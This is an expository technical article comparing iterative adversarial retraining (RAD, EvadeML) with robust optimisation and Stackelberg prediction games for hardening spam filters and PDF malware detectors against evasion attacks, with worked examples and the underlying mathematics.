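# Iterative adversarial retraining for non-linear classifiers, and where robust optimisation can replace it

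## Evasion attacks, non-linear classifiers and the robust learning problem

Iterative adversarial retraining is a way to harden a classifier, such as a spam filter or malware detector, against people who alter their messages or files to get past it. The defender attacks the classifier, adds the successful attacks to the training data and trains again. The main alternative is robust optimisation, which builds the worst possible alteration into the training problem from the start. Advocates of retraining say that robust optimisation needs mathematical structure that many working detectors lack. Judging that claim requires knowing what these detectors compute and what problem each method is meant to solve.

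### Detectors and evasion

A detector for malicious PDF files or spam works on a list of *n* measurements of each file or message, called the feature vector *x*. A binary feature records whether something is present, such as a particular word in an email. A real-valued feature records a quantity, such as the length of the message. Spam filters typically use binary features, and the best malware classifiers often do too (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018, *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*). The vectors can be very long. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, ran their spam experiments on four email collections with between 214,839 and 582,100 binary word features each.

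Every training example has a label *y*, which is +1 for malicious and −1 for benign. The trained classifier computes a score *f(x)* and labels the input malicious when the score is positive.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier mislabels it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a spammer who writes "che4p" for "cheap" to evade a filter. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters training examples to corrupt the training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also places poisoning at the training stage and evasion at deployment. The distinction is slightly less clear when a defender retrains on mail collected from outside, because the attacker's messages then enter the training data. Retraining on attacks that the defender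 generates from trusted examples doesn't let the attacker's messages in.

Attackers can't change an input freely, because it must still serve their purpose. A spam message, for example, still has to mention the product. Researchers express this limit with a cost *c(x′, x)* for turning *x* into *x′*, such as the number of words changed, and an attack budget *B*, the highest cost they assume the attacker will accept. Some domains add further limits. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) observe in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that in PDF malware an attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, and that one addition may shift several features at once.

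### Support vector machines, kernels and trees

A support vector machine (SVM) in its simplest form has a linear score, *f(x)* = *w·x* + *b*, with one weight per feature. The boundary between the two labels is then flat: a straight line if there are two features, a plane if there are three. Many flat boundaries may separate the training examples, and the SVM picks the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. Real data rarely separate cleanly, so training tolerates violations at a price, the hinge loss:

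$$\ell(f(x),y)=\max(0,\;1-y\,f(x)).$$

A malicious file with a score of 2 has a loss of 0. One with a score of 0.3 is classified correctly but has a loss of 0.7 because it is too close to the boundary. One with a score of −1 has a loss of 2. Training minimises the sum of these losses plus a penalty on the size of the weights, and the penalty keeps the margin wide.

A kernel SVM replaces the weighted sum of features with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

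$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,k(x,x_i)+b.$$

The function *k* is the kernel, and training chooses the non-negative weights *α*. Most of them come out as zero. The examples that keep a positive weight lie on the margin or on the wrong side of it. The Gaussian kernel, usually called the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, is the standard choice for curved boundaries:

$$k(x,x_i)=\exp(-\gamma\,\|x-x_i\|^2).$$

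It equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by *γ*. For binary features, the squared distance is the number of features on which the two inputs differ.

With two features, the score is the height of a surface above a plane. Malicious examples with positive weights raise the surface near them, benign ones lower it, and the boundary is the contour at height zero. Unlike a straight line, this contour can bend around a cluster of malicious files or enclose one or more separate regions.

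"Feature space" has two meanings in this literature. One is the space of measured features, with an axis for each measurement. The other is kernel space, an implicit space in which a map *φ* places each input so that *k(x, x′)* is the inner product of *φ(x)* and *φ(x′)*. The kernel machine is linear in this space, which is why SVM training still works. For the RBF kernel, the space has infinitely many dimensions and its coordinates are never written out.

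Attackers edit files and messages, which changes the measured features, and a movement in kernel space may not correspond to any edit they can make. The thesis *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) explains that the RBF kernel maps all inputs onto a sphere of radius 1, since *k(x, x)* = 1. A straight step in the direction that lowers the score fastest generally leaves that sphere and reaches a point that no file maps to. Distances in kernel space are also not proportional to distances in feature space. The squared distance in kernel space is 2 − 2*k(x, x′)*, so two files that differ enormously are barely further apart there than two that differ a good deal. An attack budget set in kernel space is therefore a different assumption from one set in feature space.

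The other relevant non-linear family is the tree ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each a sequence of yes-or-no tests on single features. Its score is constant within box-shaped regions and jumps between them, so it has no useful gradient.

### From training loss to the min-max problem

Ordinary training ignores the attacker. Writing *w* for all the trained parameters, whatever the type of classifier, it solves

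$$\min_w\;\sum_i \ell(f_w(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\Omega(w),$$

where *Ω* penalises complicated classifiers and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, put the attacker in by means of an attack oracle *O(w, x)*. This is any procedure that takes a classifier and a malicious input and returns the attacker's modified input. It might be an exact optimiser or a rough search, or it might reproduce what human attackers did in an experiment. Adversarial risk is the training loss with every malicious example replaced by the oracle's answer:

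$$L_A(w;O)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\ell(f_w(x_i),-1)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\ell(f_w(O(w,x_i)),+1)+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

Benign examples stay unchanged, on the assumption that honest senders don't try to fool the filter. The problem is difficult because *w* now appears twice in the malicious terms, once in the score and once inside the oracle, so changing the classifier also changes the attacks.

Robust optimisation fixes the attacker's behaviour in advance by assuming the worst. For the same malicious examples and an attack budget *B*, it solves the min-max problem

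$$\min_w\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\ell(f_w(x_i),-1)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\;\max_{x':\,c(x',x_i)\le B}\ell(f_w(x'),+1)+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

This is adversarial risk with an oracle that always returns the most damaging input within the budget. Other reasonable oracles do less damage. In one of Li and Vorobeychik's models, the attacker makes the smallest change that gets the file labelled benign, and leaves the file unchanged if even that change exceeds the budget.

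The min-max problem can give a much higher loss than an attacker who makes the smallest successful change would cause. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one malicious file has a score of 1.5, the smallest successful change takes it to −0.1, and spending the whole budget would take it to −2. A second file has a score of 2, and the whole budget lowers it only to 0.2. Under the hinge loss, the smallest-change attacker causes losses of 1.1 and 0. The min-max problem gives 3 and 0.8, and the 0.8 is for a file that the classifier catches either way. Li and Vorobeychik call such worst-case models overly conservative for this reason, particularly with losses like the hinge that exceed the plain count of errors. However, the min-max loss is an upper bound on the loss that any attacker within the budget can cause on the training examples, whatever their motives.

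### The game behind the formula

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding. Brückner and Scheffer model spam filtering this way, with the defender as leader, because a spammer can probe a filter that is already running. The defender's optimisation problem then contains the attacker's, a structure called bilevel optimisation. Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear, so no known algorithm solves all large cases in reasonable time.

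If the attacker's loss is the negative of the defender's, the game is zero-sum and the bilevel problem reduces to the min-max problem above, with the attacker's costs becoming a limit on how far each example may move. The order of play still matters. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the leader's best choice is a saddle point, where neither player gains by changing its choice alone, only if, essentially, swapping the min and the max leaves the value unchanged. There is no general reason to expect this condition to hold with non-linear scores and binary inputs.

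Real attackers probably don't play a zero-sum game. Brückner and Scheffer point out that a fraudster who wants to make money from stolen account details isn't trying to make the filter perform as badly as possible. Their experiments suggest the same. They trained filters on small samples of old email and tested them on later email, comparing methods period by period. A Stackelberg model in which the sender simply dislikes high scores significantly beat the zero-sum version 48 times and lost to it 9 times. The zero-sum version still beat an ordinary SVM by 50 to 8. These tests used linear kernels and email that had changed naturally over the years, and nobody was attacking the filters, so the results are evidence of how senders usually behave but little evidence of the worst they could do.

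Without the zero-sum assumption, the attacker may have several equally good responses that hurt the defender by different amounts, and the defender does not know which one the attacker will choose. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, assume that the attacker chooses the one that is worst for the defender. In the zero-sum case such ties are harmless, because responses that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender.

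### Why non-linearity makes the attacker's problem hard

Both adversarial risk and the min-max problem require finding the best attack on the classifier from a given file. This is easy for a linear score over real-valued features, and there is a formula for common budgets. The gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest, is the weight vector *w* everywhere, so the attacker changes the features in the same direction from any starting point.

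A kernel SVM has a different gradient at every point. Suppose there is a single real-valued feature, with one malicious training example at 0, one benign example at 3, and the score

$$f(x)=e^{-x^2}-e^{-(x-3)^2}+0.1.$$

An attacker who starts at *x* = 0.5 and follows the slope downhill moves right, into the benign hollow, and evades detection. An attacker who starts at −0.5 is on the other side of the malicious hill, so downhill is to the left, where the score levels off at 0.1 and never turns negative. A successful attack exists just past *x* = 1.66, about 2.2 units to the right of this starting point and within a budget of 2.5, but gradient descent doesn't find it.

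Biggio and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a two-feature example. When the boundary encloses the benign class, descent can move into flat regions far from any training data and stop there without evading the classifier. They therefore add a term to the attacker's objective that rewards closeness to known benign examples, which steers the search back towards regions where the score is low. This makes the path less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach a given score.

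A low evasion rate can result from a weak attack as well as from a strong classifier. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes a case from 2013, when Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a PDF malware detector built on an RBF SVM and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious examples. They suspected that the non-linear transformation itself made the detector robust. Gradient attacks designed for non-linear classifiers later showed that it did not, and Šrndić and Laskov successfully used one against detectors of this kind.

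Binary features also make the search hard, because *n* features give 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible inputs, which is already more than a billion for *n* = 30. Even if the attacker changes exactly three of the 214,839 words in Brückner and Scheffer's smallest vocabulary, there are about 1.65 quadrillion ways to do it. Gradient descent passes through inputs that can't exist, such as an email that contains half a word, so the attacker has to move back to a valid neighbour. Li and Vorobeychik cite a proof that finding the optimal evasion is NP-hard even for linear classifiers with binary features, when the attacker learns about the classifier by querying it, although good approximations exist.

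The usual workaround is local search. Li and Vorobeychik pick a feature at random, change it if that improves the attack, and repeat. They run the search from several random starting points because any single run may get stuck. With enough restarts, it eventually finds the best attack. This can take exponentially long in principle, but a few restarts were usually enough in their experiments. They acknowledge that if the search misses attacks a more capable opponent would find, the defender trains against an attacker who is too weak.

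## The case for retraining on generated attacks

Advocates of retraining accept that nobody can write down the best attack on a non-linear classifier, but they argue that the defender doesn't need to, because the defender can run an attack program and train on whatever evades the classifier. Li and colleagues formalised this as an algorithm called RAD (Retraining with ADversarial examples), which Li and Vorobeychik developed further. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) made the strongest claim for the approach in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, where they said it was the only defence they could apply to all the malware detectors they studied.

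### The RAD algorithm

RAD needs a training algorithm, an attack oracle *O* and labelled training data *X*. It runs as follows.

1. Give each malicious training example *x<sub>i</sub>* an empty list *N<sub>i</sub>*.
2. Train the classifier on *X* together with everything in the lists.
3. For each malicious example, run the oracle against the classifier just trained to get *x′* = *O(w, x<sub>i</sub>)*.
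4. If *x′* evades the classifier and is not yet in *N<sub>i</sub>*, add it to *N<sub>i</sub>* with the label malicious.
5. If step 4 added anything for any example, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop and output the classifier.

Every attack in step 3 starts from the original malicious example, not from an earlier attack. Li and Vorobeychik treat each malicious example as the message its sender would send if there were no filter, so they measure the attacker's costs from that message.

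Labelling generated attacks costs nothing, because each one takes the label of the file it was made from, on the assumption that the changes have not made it harmless. A filter operator who retrains on real mail has to pay people to label it, and spammers may have changed tactics by the time the labels arrive.

Step 4 adds attacks and never removes them. Each round can add one for every malicious example, so the malicious share of the training data grows. A defender might want to delete or down-weight old attacks to restore the balance, but Li and colleagues warn that this forfeits their guarantee that the final training loss is an upper bound on the lowest achievable adversarial risk.

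They also suggest two ways to save time. The defender can group similar malicious examples and generate attacks only from the centre of each group, which cut running time in their tests and left accuracy fairly stable. If the classifier learns by stochastic gradient descent, which makes small corrections from a few examples at a time, it can update on the new attacks alone instead of starting again each round.

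### A worked example

One simple non-linear classifier gives each input the label of the nearest training example. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with benign examples at 0 and 6 and a malicious one at 3. The classifier then labels everything between 1.5 and 4.5 malicious. The attacker starts at 3 and can move by up to 2.9 in either direction, to any point from 0.1 to 5.9.

An attacker who moves only just past the nearest boundary produces the following rounds. The attacks are rounded to the boundary, and ties go to the left.

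| Round | Region labelled malicious | Attack added | Distance from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 to 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 to 5.25 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 0.375 to 5.25 | 5.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.375 to 5.625 | 0.375 | 2.625 |
| 6 | 0.1875 to 5.625 | 5.625 | 2.625 |
| 7 | 0.1875 to 5.8125 | 0.1875 | 2.8125 |
| 8 | 0.09375 to 5.8125 | 5.8125 | 2.8125 |
| 9 | 0.09375 to 5.90625 | none | 2.90625 needed |

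The loop adds eight attacks and trains the classifier nine times. An attacker who moves as far as possible goes to 0.1 in the first round and to 5.9 in the second. The classifier then labels everything from 0.05 to 5.95 malicious, and the loop stops after two additions and three trainings. With either attacker, the final classifier catches every reachable point, so the choice of attack here affects little except the number of rounds. The choice matters more with an RBF kernel, because the influence of an added example fades with distance, and a far-off attack may leave points in between that the classifier still misses.

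The example also shows why the defender has to keep old attacks in the training data. If the defender kept only the latest attack, the data after round 2 would contain 4.5 but no longer 1.5. The left boundary would return to 1.5 and the attacker would go back there, so the two attacks would alternate forever.

Retraining has a drawback even in this tiny case. The first classifier labels an honest input at 0.5 as benign, but both retrained classifiers label it as malicious.

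### From one-shot retraining to the loop

Operators of spam filters were retraining long before RAD. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) complained in *Adversarial Classification* that the only remedy for adapting attackers was to rebuild the classifier by hand repeatedly. They modelled filtering as a game and computed a classifier that is optimal against the attacker's optimal strategy. In their spam experiments, it greatly outperformed a standard classifier. Li and Vorobeychik point out that this game stops after two moves. The attacker responds to an ordinary classifier and the learner responds to that attacker, but the attacker does not then respond to the new classifier.

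Retraining once on generated attacks has the same weakness. In the example above, a defender who stops after one round has added the attack at 1.5, and the attacker then evades just as easily at 4.5. Li and Vorobeychik conclude that retraining once offers no significant robustness, whether the new data come from the field or from an attack program. Similarly, Tong and colleagues found that a strong attack on one PDF malware detector began to fail noticeably only after six of ten rounds.

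In 2007 Choon Hui Teo and colleagues proposed a zero-sum method that trains against the most damaging change to each example, and suggested that their way of solving it was equivalent to retraining. Li and colleagues deny that the two are equivalent. They see Alex Kantchelian and colleagues' 2015 work on hardening tree ensembles as closer to retraining. That work repeated the attack and the training but did not analyse what this achieves.

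Neural network researchers arrived at repeated attacks by another route. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked an image classifier by shifting every pixel a fixed amount *ε* in whichever direction raises the loss *J*:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(w,x,y)\big).$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes training a network with half the weight on clean images and half on attacked ones, computing fresh attacks against the current network throughout. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this training cut the error rate on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network misclassified an attacked image, it was still highly confident, at 81.4% on average.

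The direction of these attacks mattered a great deal. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues shifted each pixel by *ε* in a random direction during training, and the resulting network still had an error rate of 86.2% under the real attack. Li and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the attacks as "essentially randomly chosen". The method differs from RAD in that it needs a gradient and doesn't keep old attacks. Li and Vorobeychik note that mixing attacks and gradient steps in this way loses RAD's guarantee.

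### The coordinate-greedy attack

RAD accepts any oracle, but most of its tests use one called coordinate greedy. Its starting point is an attacker who wants a low score and a small change, and who gains nothing if the classifier still catches the result:

$$\min_{x'}\;\min\{0,f(x')\}+c(x',x).$$

This objective gives a search program no help at the start. As long as the score is positive, the first term is zero, so a change that takes the score from 2 to 0.1 looks like a pure cost. Li and colleagues therefore minimise

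$$Q(x')=f(x')+c(x',x),$$

which rewards every reduction in the score. They check the result afterwards, and if the score is still not negative, the attacker gives up and keeps the original. They prove that nothing is lost by the substitution: whenever evasion is worth its cost, the best point for *Q* evades the classifier and is also a best point for the original objective.

Coordinate greedy is the local search described earlier, applied to *Q* one random feature at a time until *Q* has almost stopped changing. With a continuous feature *j*, an improvement is a small step down the slope in that feature alone,

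$$x'_j\leftarrow x'_j-\tau\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial x'_j},$$

where *τ* is the step size. With a binary feature, the program computes *Q* for both values and keeps the lower one. This requires no derivative at all, only the ability to score an input. With 2,000 binary features, trying a change to each of them once takes only 2,000 evaluations.

Changing one feature at a time can miss changes that only work together. Here is a made-up filter with two suspicious words, where each change carries a penalty of 0.5 for the spammer.

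| Words left in the email | Score | Cost of changes | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First only | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Second only | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Neither | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Removing both words easily evades the filter. Removing either word alone makes *Q* worse, so a search that starts from the original email never finds this attack, and the program reports that none exists. This could not happen with a linear score, because the effects of the two removals would add up and the email with neither word would score 1.4.

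The remedy is to restart the search from random combinations of the two words. Each restart succeeds half the time. The search is already at its goal if it starts with neither word and is stuck if it starts with both. If it starts with one, the result depends on which feature it tries first. Five independent restarts all fail with probability 1/32, or about 3%. Real filters have far more features and may have much worse traps, so how quickly restarts reduce the failure rate needs to be measured for each classifier.

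### The generality argument

RAD treats the learner and the attacker as black boxes, calling one to train a model and the other to generate an attack. A company with a working detector can therefore keep its features and training code and wrap the retraining loop around them. The same loop works for a naive Bayes filter, an RBF SVM or a neural network.

Methods that optimise directly against the attacker must include the attacker's behaviour in the training problem. The exact solver that Li and Vorobeychik present alongside RAD works only for linear classifiers with a particular penalty on the weights, and it can handle only dozens of features, compared with thousands for RAD. They add that Brückner and Scheffer's method requires features that can take any value and restricts the loss and the form of the attacker's cost function.

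The freedom to choose the attack is probably more useful than the freedom to choose the learner. The attack oracle can be a program that edits actual files instead of a formula.

Tong and colleagues used such a program, EvadeML, which randomly inserts, deletes and swaps objects inside a malicious PDF file. It scores each variant with the detector and opens it in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what the file does. EvadeML then makes further edits to the variants that the detector scores as more benign and that still behave maliciously. To harden a detector, the defender extracts the features of EvadeML's final files and adds them to the training data.

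It is hard to see how to put EvadeML inside a min-max problem. The inner maximum ranges over all inputs that the attacker can produce, which here are the feature vectors of all PDF files that remain malicious. No known list of inequalities describes this set. The only way to test whether a vector belongs to it is to build the file and run it in a sandbox, and the sandbox's verdict provides no gradient for the maximisation.

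Tong and colleagues studied four detectors.

| Detector | Features | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 binary | Which paths occur in the tree of objects that makes up the file |
| Hidost | 961 binary | The same, with equivalent paths merged |
| PDFRate-R | 135 real-valued | Metadata and content, such as file size and counts of keywords |
| PDFRate-B | 135 binary | The PDFRate-R features, reduced to zero or non-zero |

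All four were SVMs with an RBF kernel. Tong and colleagues considered three families of defence generally effective: game-theoretic methods, robust optimisation and iterative retraining. They ruled out the first two because these need special structure, such as continuous features and differentiability, and often also a linear model or a particular type of neural network. Retraining was therefore the "sole defense" they could apply uniformly.

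They wanted a defence that applied "uniformly" to all four detectors so that the results would be comparable, which ruled out any method that worked on only three. PDFRate-R has real-valued features and a smooth kernel, so their objections about continuity and differentiability don't apply to it. The original PDFRate was a random forest, a tree ensemble, but they chose an SVM version to match the other detectors. They also say that robust methods "to date" had all used feature-space attacks, which describes the literature at the time but doesn't show that anything else is impossible.

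Realisable attacks are a more lasting obstacle, since they would hinder robust optimisation even for a linear detector. A direct method can't train on the realisable attack itself, but a defender could still use a direct method against a simplified feature-space attack and hope the protection carries over to real files. Tong and colleagues tried the same substitution with retraining, and it worked well on some detectors and poorly on others.

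Retraining can use any attack that can be run, but running time limits how many files can be attacked. Each EvadeML search went through up to 20 generations of 48 variants, so a single starting file could require scoring up to 960 variants and opening them in a sandbox. To keep the running time down, Tong and colleagues attacked only 40 of the 5,586 malicious training files in each round.

### Tests on email and handwritten digits

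Li and colleagues tested RAD on email from the Enron corporation, with the relative frequencies of 2,000 words as features, and on MNIST, with the 784 pixels of each image. They trained logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities), an SVM and a neural network with three hidden layers, each with and without retraining. The simulated attacker paid

$$c(x',x)=\exp\Big(\kappa\sqrt{1+\textstyle\sum_j(x'_j-x_j)^2}\Big),$$

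where *κ* is the attacker's sensitivity to cost, and a small *κ* means a strong attacker. With binary features, for example, changing 15 of them costs 5.74 more than changing none if *κ* is 0.5, but only 0.39 more if *κ* is 0.1.

Without retraining, performance fell sharply for small *κ*, especially for the two linear classifiers on the Enron data. With retraining, accuracy, precision (the share of flagged inputs that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious inputs that get flagged) stayed high and hardly depended on *κ*. When the loop ran until no new attacks appeared, it usually took 5 to 20 rounds. Versions of the Enron test with binary features gave similar results.

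The SVM in these main results has a linear kernel. Results for an RBF SVM appear only in the supplement, in two plots for Enron with binary features and an attacker with a fixed budget who may query the classifier 30 or 40 times. Li and colleagues say little about these plots except that other attack models generally gave similar results. The attack algorithms they cite for this setting assume a linear score, or at least that one of the two classes forms a convex region, and an RBF boundary generally satisfies neither condition. RAD's own tests therefore provide little evidence about the classifiers for which the case for retraining matters most. Most of that evidence comes from the PDF detectors of Tong and colleagues.

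Without attacks, retrained classifiers were never significantly worse than ordinary ones and were sometimes better. This is surprising, because training on thousands of extra malicious examples would be expected to make a filter flag more legitimate messages. However, the comparison uses MNIST, whose classes Li and colleagues describe as far easier to separate than Enron's, so the result may not carry over to spam filters.

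The digits also show a problem with the inherited labels. In one test, 1 and 4 were the malicious digits and the attacker wanted them classified as 2 or 7. To get past the linear SVM, the attacker had to alter a 1 until it looked almost like a 2. RAD would add that image to the training data as a 1. EvadeML avoids this by checking that each file is still harmful, but a feature-space attack relies on its cost formula to limit the changes.

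In most of these tests, the attacker used the same search and cost function that the defender had trained against. Li and colleagues therefore also tested a defender that trained against the exponential cost above while the attacker's cost was quadratic, and retraining still worked. In another test, the attacker could swap equivalent features, such as different spellings of a word, at no cost. Li and Vorobeychik found that such swaps considerably raised the error of ordinary classifiers, including an RBF SVM, and raised it further when more letters could change. They report that RAD was considerably robust to several wrong assumptions of this kind. These results are encouraging, but in each case the defender was wrong about the cost of a change and still knew which features the attacker could edit.

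### An oracle modelled on people

The oracle that departs furthest from optimisation imitates human evaders. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) present it in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*. They recruited 265 people online to edit spam and phishing emails. In each task, a participant had 20 attempts to get an edited version of one of ten emails past a filter. Successful versions scored higher the closer they stayed to the original, and the best score determined the participant's pay, between $1 and $5.

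People found it hard to get past the filter, which caught 77% of their submissions, and 82% when the experimenters reversed a random tenth of its decisions. Over 45% of the edits replaced a word with one that differed by a character or two, often a deliberate misspelling. Fewer than 3% used a synonym.

Ke and colleagues then built a synthetic evader from these records. For each word in the filter's vocabulary, a separate SVM predicts whether a person will add or remove that word in the next attempt, given the last two attempts, the feedback on them and some facts about the person. Another model predicts when the person will substitute another word for a deleted one. The synthetic evader's average scores were close to the human averages, at 29.9 versus 26.9 with the ordinary filter and 20.8 versus 20.3 with the noisy one.

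The synthetic evader has no objective to minimise and no attack budget, so it cannot be included in the min-max problem, but RAD can use it like any other oracle. Li and colleagues ran it for up to ten attempts per email to generate training attacks, then tested the retrained SVM on the emails that the participants had written. The retrained filter caught more of these emails than the ordinary one. On the larger Enron data, with the synthetic evader as the attacker, the retrained filter's performance hardly changed with the number of attempts.

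They also found that people were much weaker attackers than the optimising programs, and concluded that automated attacks probably overstate the danger in many settings. The experiment supports this less firmly than it seems to, because the participants had written their emails to get past a different classifier and never had a chance to respond to the retrained one. Li and colleagues describe the original filter as an SVM, but Ke and colleagues used naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats each word as separate evidence, and used SVMs to model the participants.

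## The case for solving the robust problem directly

Retraining trains a classifier only on the attacks that the oracle returned, and the defender doesn't know which attacks the oracle missed. Robust optimisation covers every change in a stated set, such as every change of at most 0.1 to each feature, including those an attack program would miss. The result is also easier to check where the worst case has a formula, because anyone who has the weights can calculate whether any allowed change to a given file would evade the classifier, without running an attack.

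### The linear case

Suppose the score is *f(x)* = *w·x* + *b*, and the attacker adds a change *δ* to a malicious file *x*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *B* for some norm. The hinge loss on a malicious file rises as its score falls, so the worst change is the one that lowers the score most. The change moves the score by *w·δ*. The largest value of *w·δ* over all changes of size 1 is called the dual norm of *w*, written ‖*w*‖<sub>\*</sub>. A change of size *B* in the opposite direction therefore lowers the score by *B*‖*w*‖<sub>\*</sub>, and no change within the budget lowers it further:

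$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le B}\ell(f(x+\delta),+1)=\max\big(0,\;1-f(x)+B\,\|w\|_*\big).$$

This is the ordinary hinge loss with the file's margin, here simply its score, cut by the budget times the dual norm.

Take *w* = (2, −1) and let the attacker change each feature by up to 0.1. Lowering the first feature by 0.1 takes 0.2 off the score, and raising the second by 0.1 takes off another 0.1. The margin shrinks by 0.3. A file with a score of 1.2 has an ordinary loss of 0 and a worst-case loss of 0.1. Any file with a score above 0.3 is safe from every attack in the set, and this holds for new files as well as training files. The cut depends on how the defender measures the change:

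| Limit on the attacker's change | Dual norm of (2, −1) | Cut in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in each feature | Sum of absolute weights: 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 in straight-line distance | Length of *w*: 2.24 | 0.224 |
| 0.1 in total over all features | Largest absolute weight: 2 | 0.2 |

Putting the formula into the min-max problem removes the inner maximum:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\ell(f(x_i),-1)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\max\big(0,\,1-f(x_i)+B\|w\|_*\big)+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

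With the usual penalties, this problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Standard solvers can find it, and the problem has no more unknowns than ordinary SVM training.

Robust optimisation can handle binary features, at least for linear classifiers and attackers who do as much damage as they can, so the claim that it needs continuous features is too broad. If the attacker may flip up to *k* features, the defender works out how much each flip would lower the score and adds up the *k* largest reductions. With weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a file (1, 0, 1), the three flips lower the score by 2, 1 and 0.5, so an attacker with two flips can lower it by 3. The worst-case loss is still convex in the weights, because it is the maximum of a finite number of convex functions. Li and Vorobeychik credit Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis with a 2006 learning algorithm of this general kind,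 for an attacker who deletes features.

### Regularisation as robustness

An ordinary SVM already solves one robust problem. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the penalty on the weights is equivalent to protection against an adversary who has one budget *c* to share among all the training examples:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_i\ell(f(x_i+\delta_i),y_i)=\min_{w,b}\;c\,\|w\|_*+\sum_i\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

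The theorem requires that no linear classifier separates the training data. Every candidate classifier then misclassifies at least one example, whose hinge loss is already positive. An adversary who uses the whole budget on that example raises the total loss by *c*‖*w*‖<sub>\*</sub>. Splitting the budget across examples can't raise the total loss any further, because each example's loss rises by at most ‖*w*‖<sub>\*</sub> times its share.

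The shared budget is a weak threat, so withstanding it does not show that every SVM resists evasion. With *w* = (2, −1) and a shared budget of 0.1 per feature, the adversary can add at most 0.3 to the loss of the entire training set. If each of 1,000 malicious examples has its own budget of 0.1 per feature, the total loss can rise by as much as 300. Spammers don't share a budget, so separate budgets describe evasion better.

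Xu and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to explain why regularised SVMs do well on new data. They consider separate budgets overly conservative because they let every example change in the worst way at once. They note that an ordinary regularised SVM often beats a classifier trained with separate budgets when the disturbance is neutral noise. They also prove a version of the theorem in kernel space, where the changes need not correspond to any edit of a file.

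The theorem tells a defender which penalty to choose for a given kind of change. If changes are measured by the number of words altered, the matching penalty is the largest absolute weight, which discourages the classifier from relying heavily on any one word. Li and Vorobeychik tested an SVM with this penalty against an attacker who makes the smallest successful change within a set limit, and their own direct method did significantly better.

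### Stackelberg prediction games

Brückner and Scheffer's prediction games drop the zero-sum assumption and still reduce the two-level problem to one that a standard solver can handle. Suppose the sender of a message *x* dislikes high scores, to a degree given by a loss *ℓ<sub>a</sub>*, and pays for changes in proportion to their squared distance:

$$\min_{x'}\;\ell_a(w\cdot x')+\frac{\rho}{2}\,\|x'-x\|^2.$$

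At the minimum, the gradient is zero, which gives

$$x'=x-\frac{\ell_a'(w\cdot x')}{\rho}\,w.$$

The sender always moves the message against the weight vector, so the only unknown is the distance. Training can therefore replace each sender's optimisation problem with a single equation for that distance.

In the simplest version, the sender's loss is the score itself, so its slope is 1 and every message moves by −*w*/*ρ*. With *w* = (2, −1) and *ρ* = 10, the change is (−0.2, 0.1) and the score falls by 0.5. The classifier therefore avoids any loss on spam that scored at least 1.5 before the change, and on legitimate messages that scored −0.5 or lower. Brückner and Scheffer show that this version is equivalent to an existing method, the SVM with uneven margins.

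A second version uses the loss log(1 + *e<sup>z</sup>*), where *z* is the message's score. This loss flattens out at low scores, so senders whose messages already pass the filter have little reason to change them. When Brückner and Scheffer set the penalty for changing a message to the lowest value they tried, spammers in the model added 14.6 words and deleted 17.6 on average, compared with 1.4 and 1.6 for senders of legitimate mail.

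Their theorem imposes three conditions:

- The sender can reach every point in the space where the classifier is linear.
- The sender's loss is convex and has a continuous derivative.
- The cost of a change is the squared distance in that same space.

If the first condition fails, setting the gradient to zero may give a message that can't exist, and the sender's real best response may change abruptly as the weights change. Binary word features violate this condition, and so does the RBF kernel, because all real inputs lie on a sphere in kernel space. A zero-sum sender violates the second condition, since the negative of a convex loss is convex only if the loss is linear.

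Even when all three conditions hold, the training problem is generally not convex. Brückner and Scheffer's solver finds a point that satisfies the conditions for a local optimum, but a better classifier may exist.

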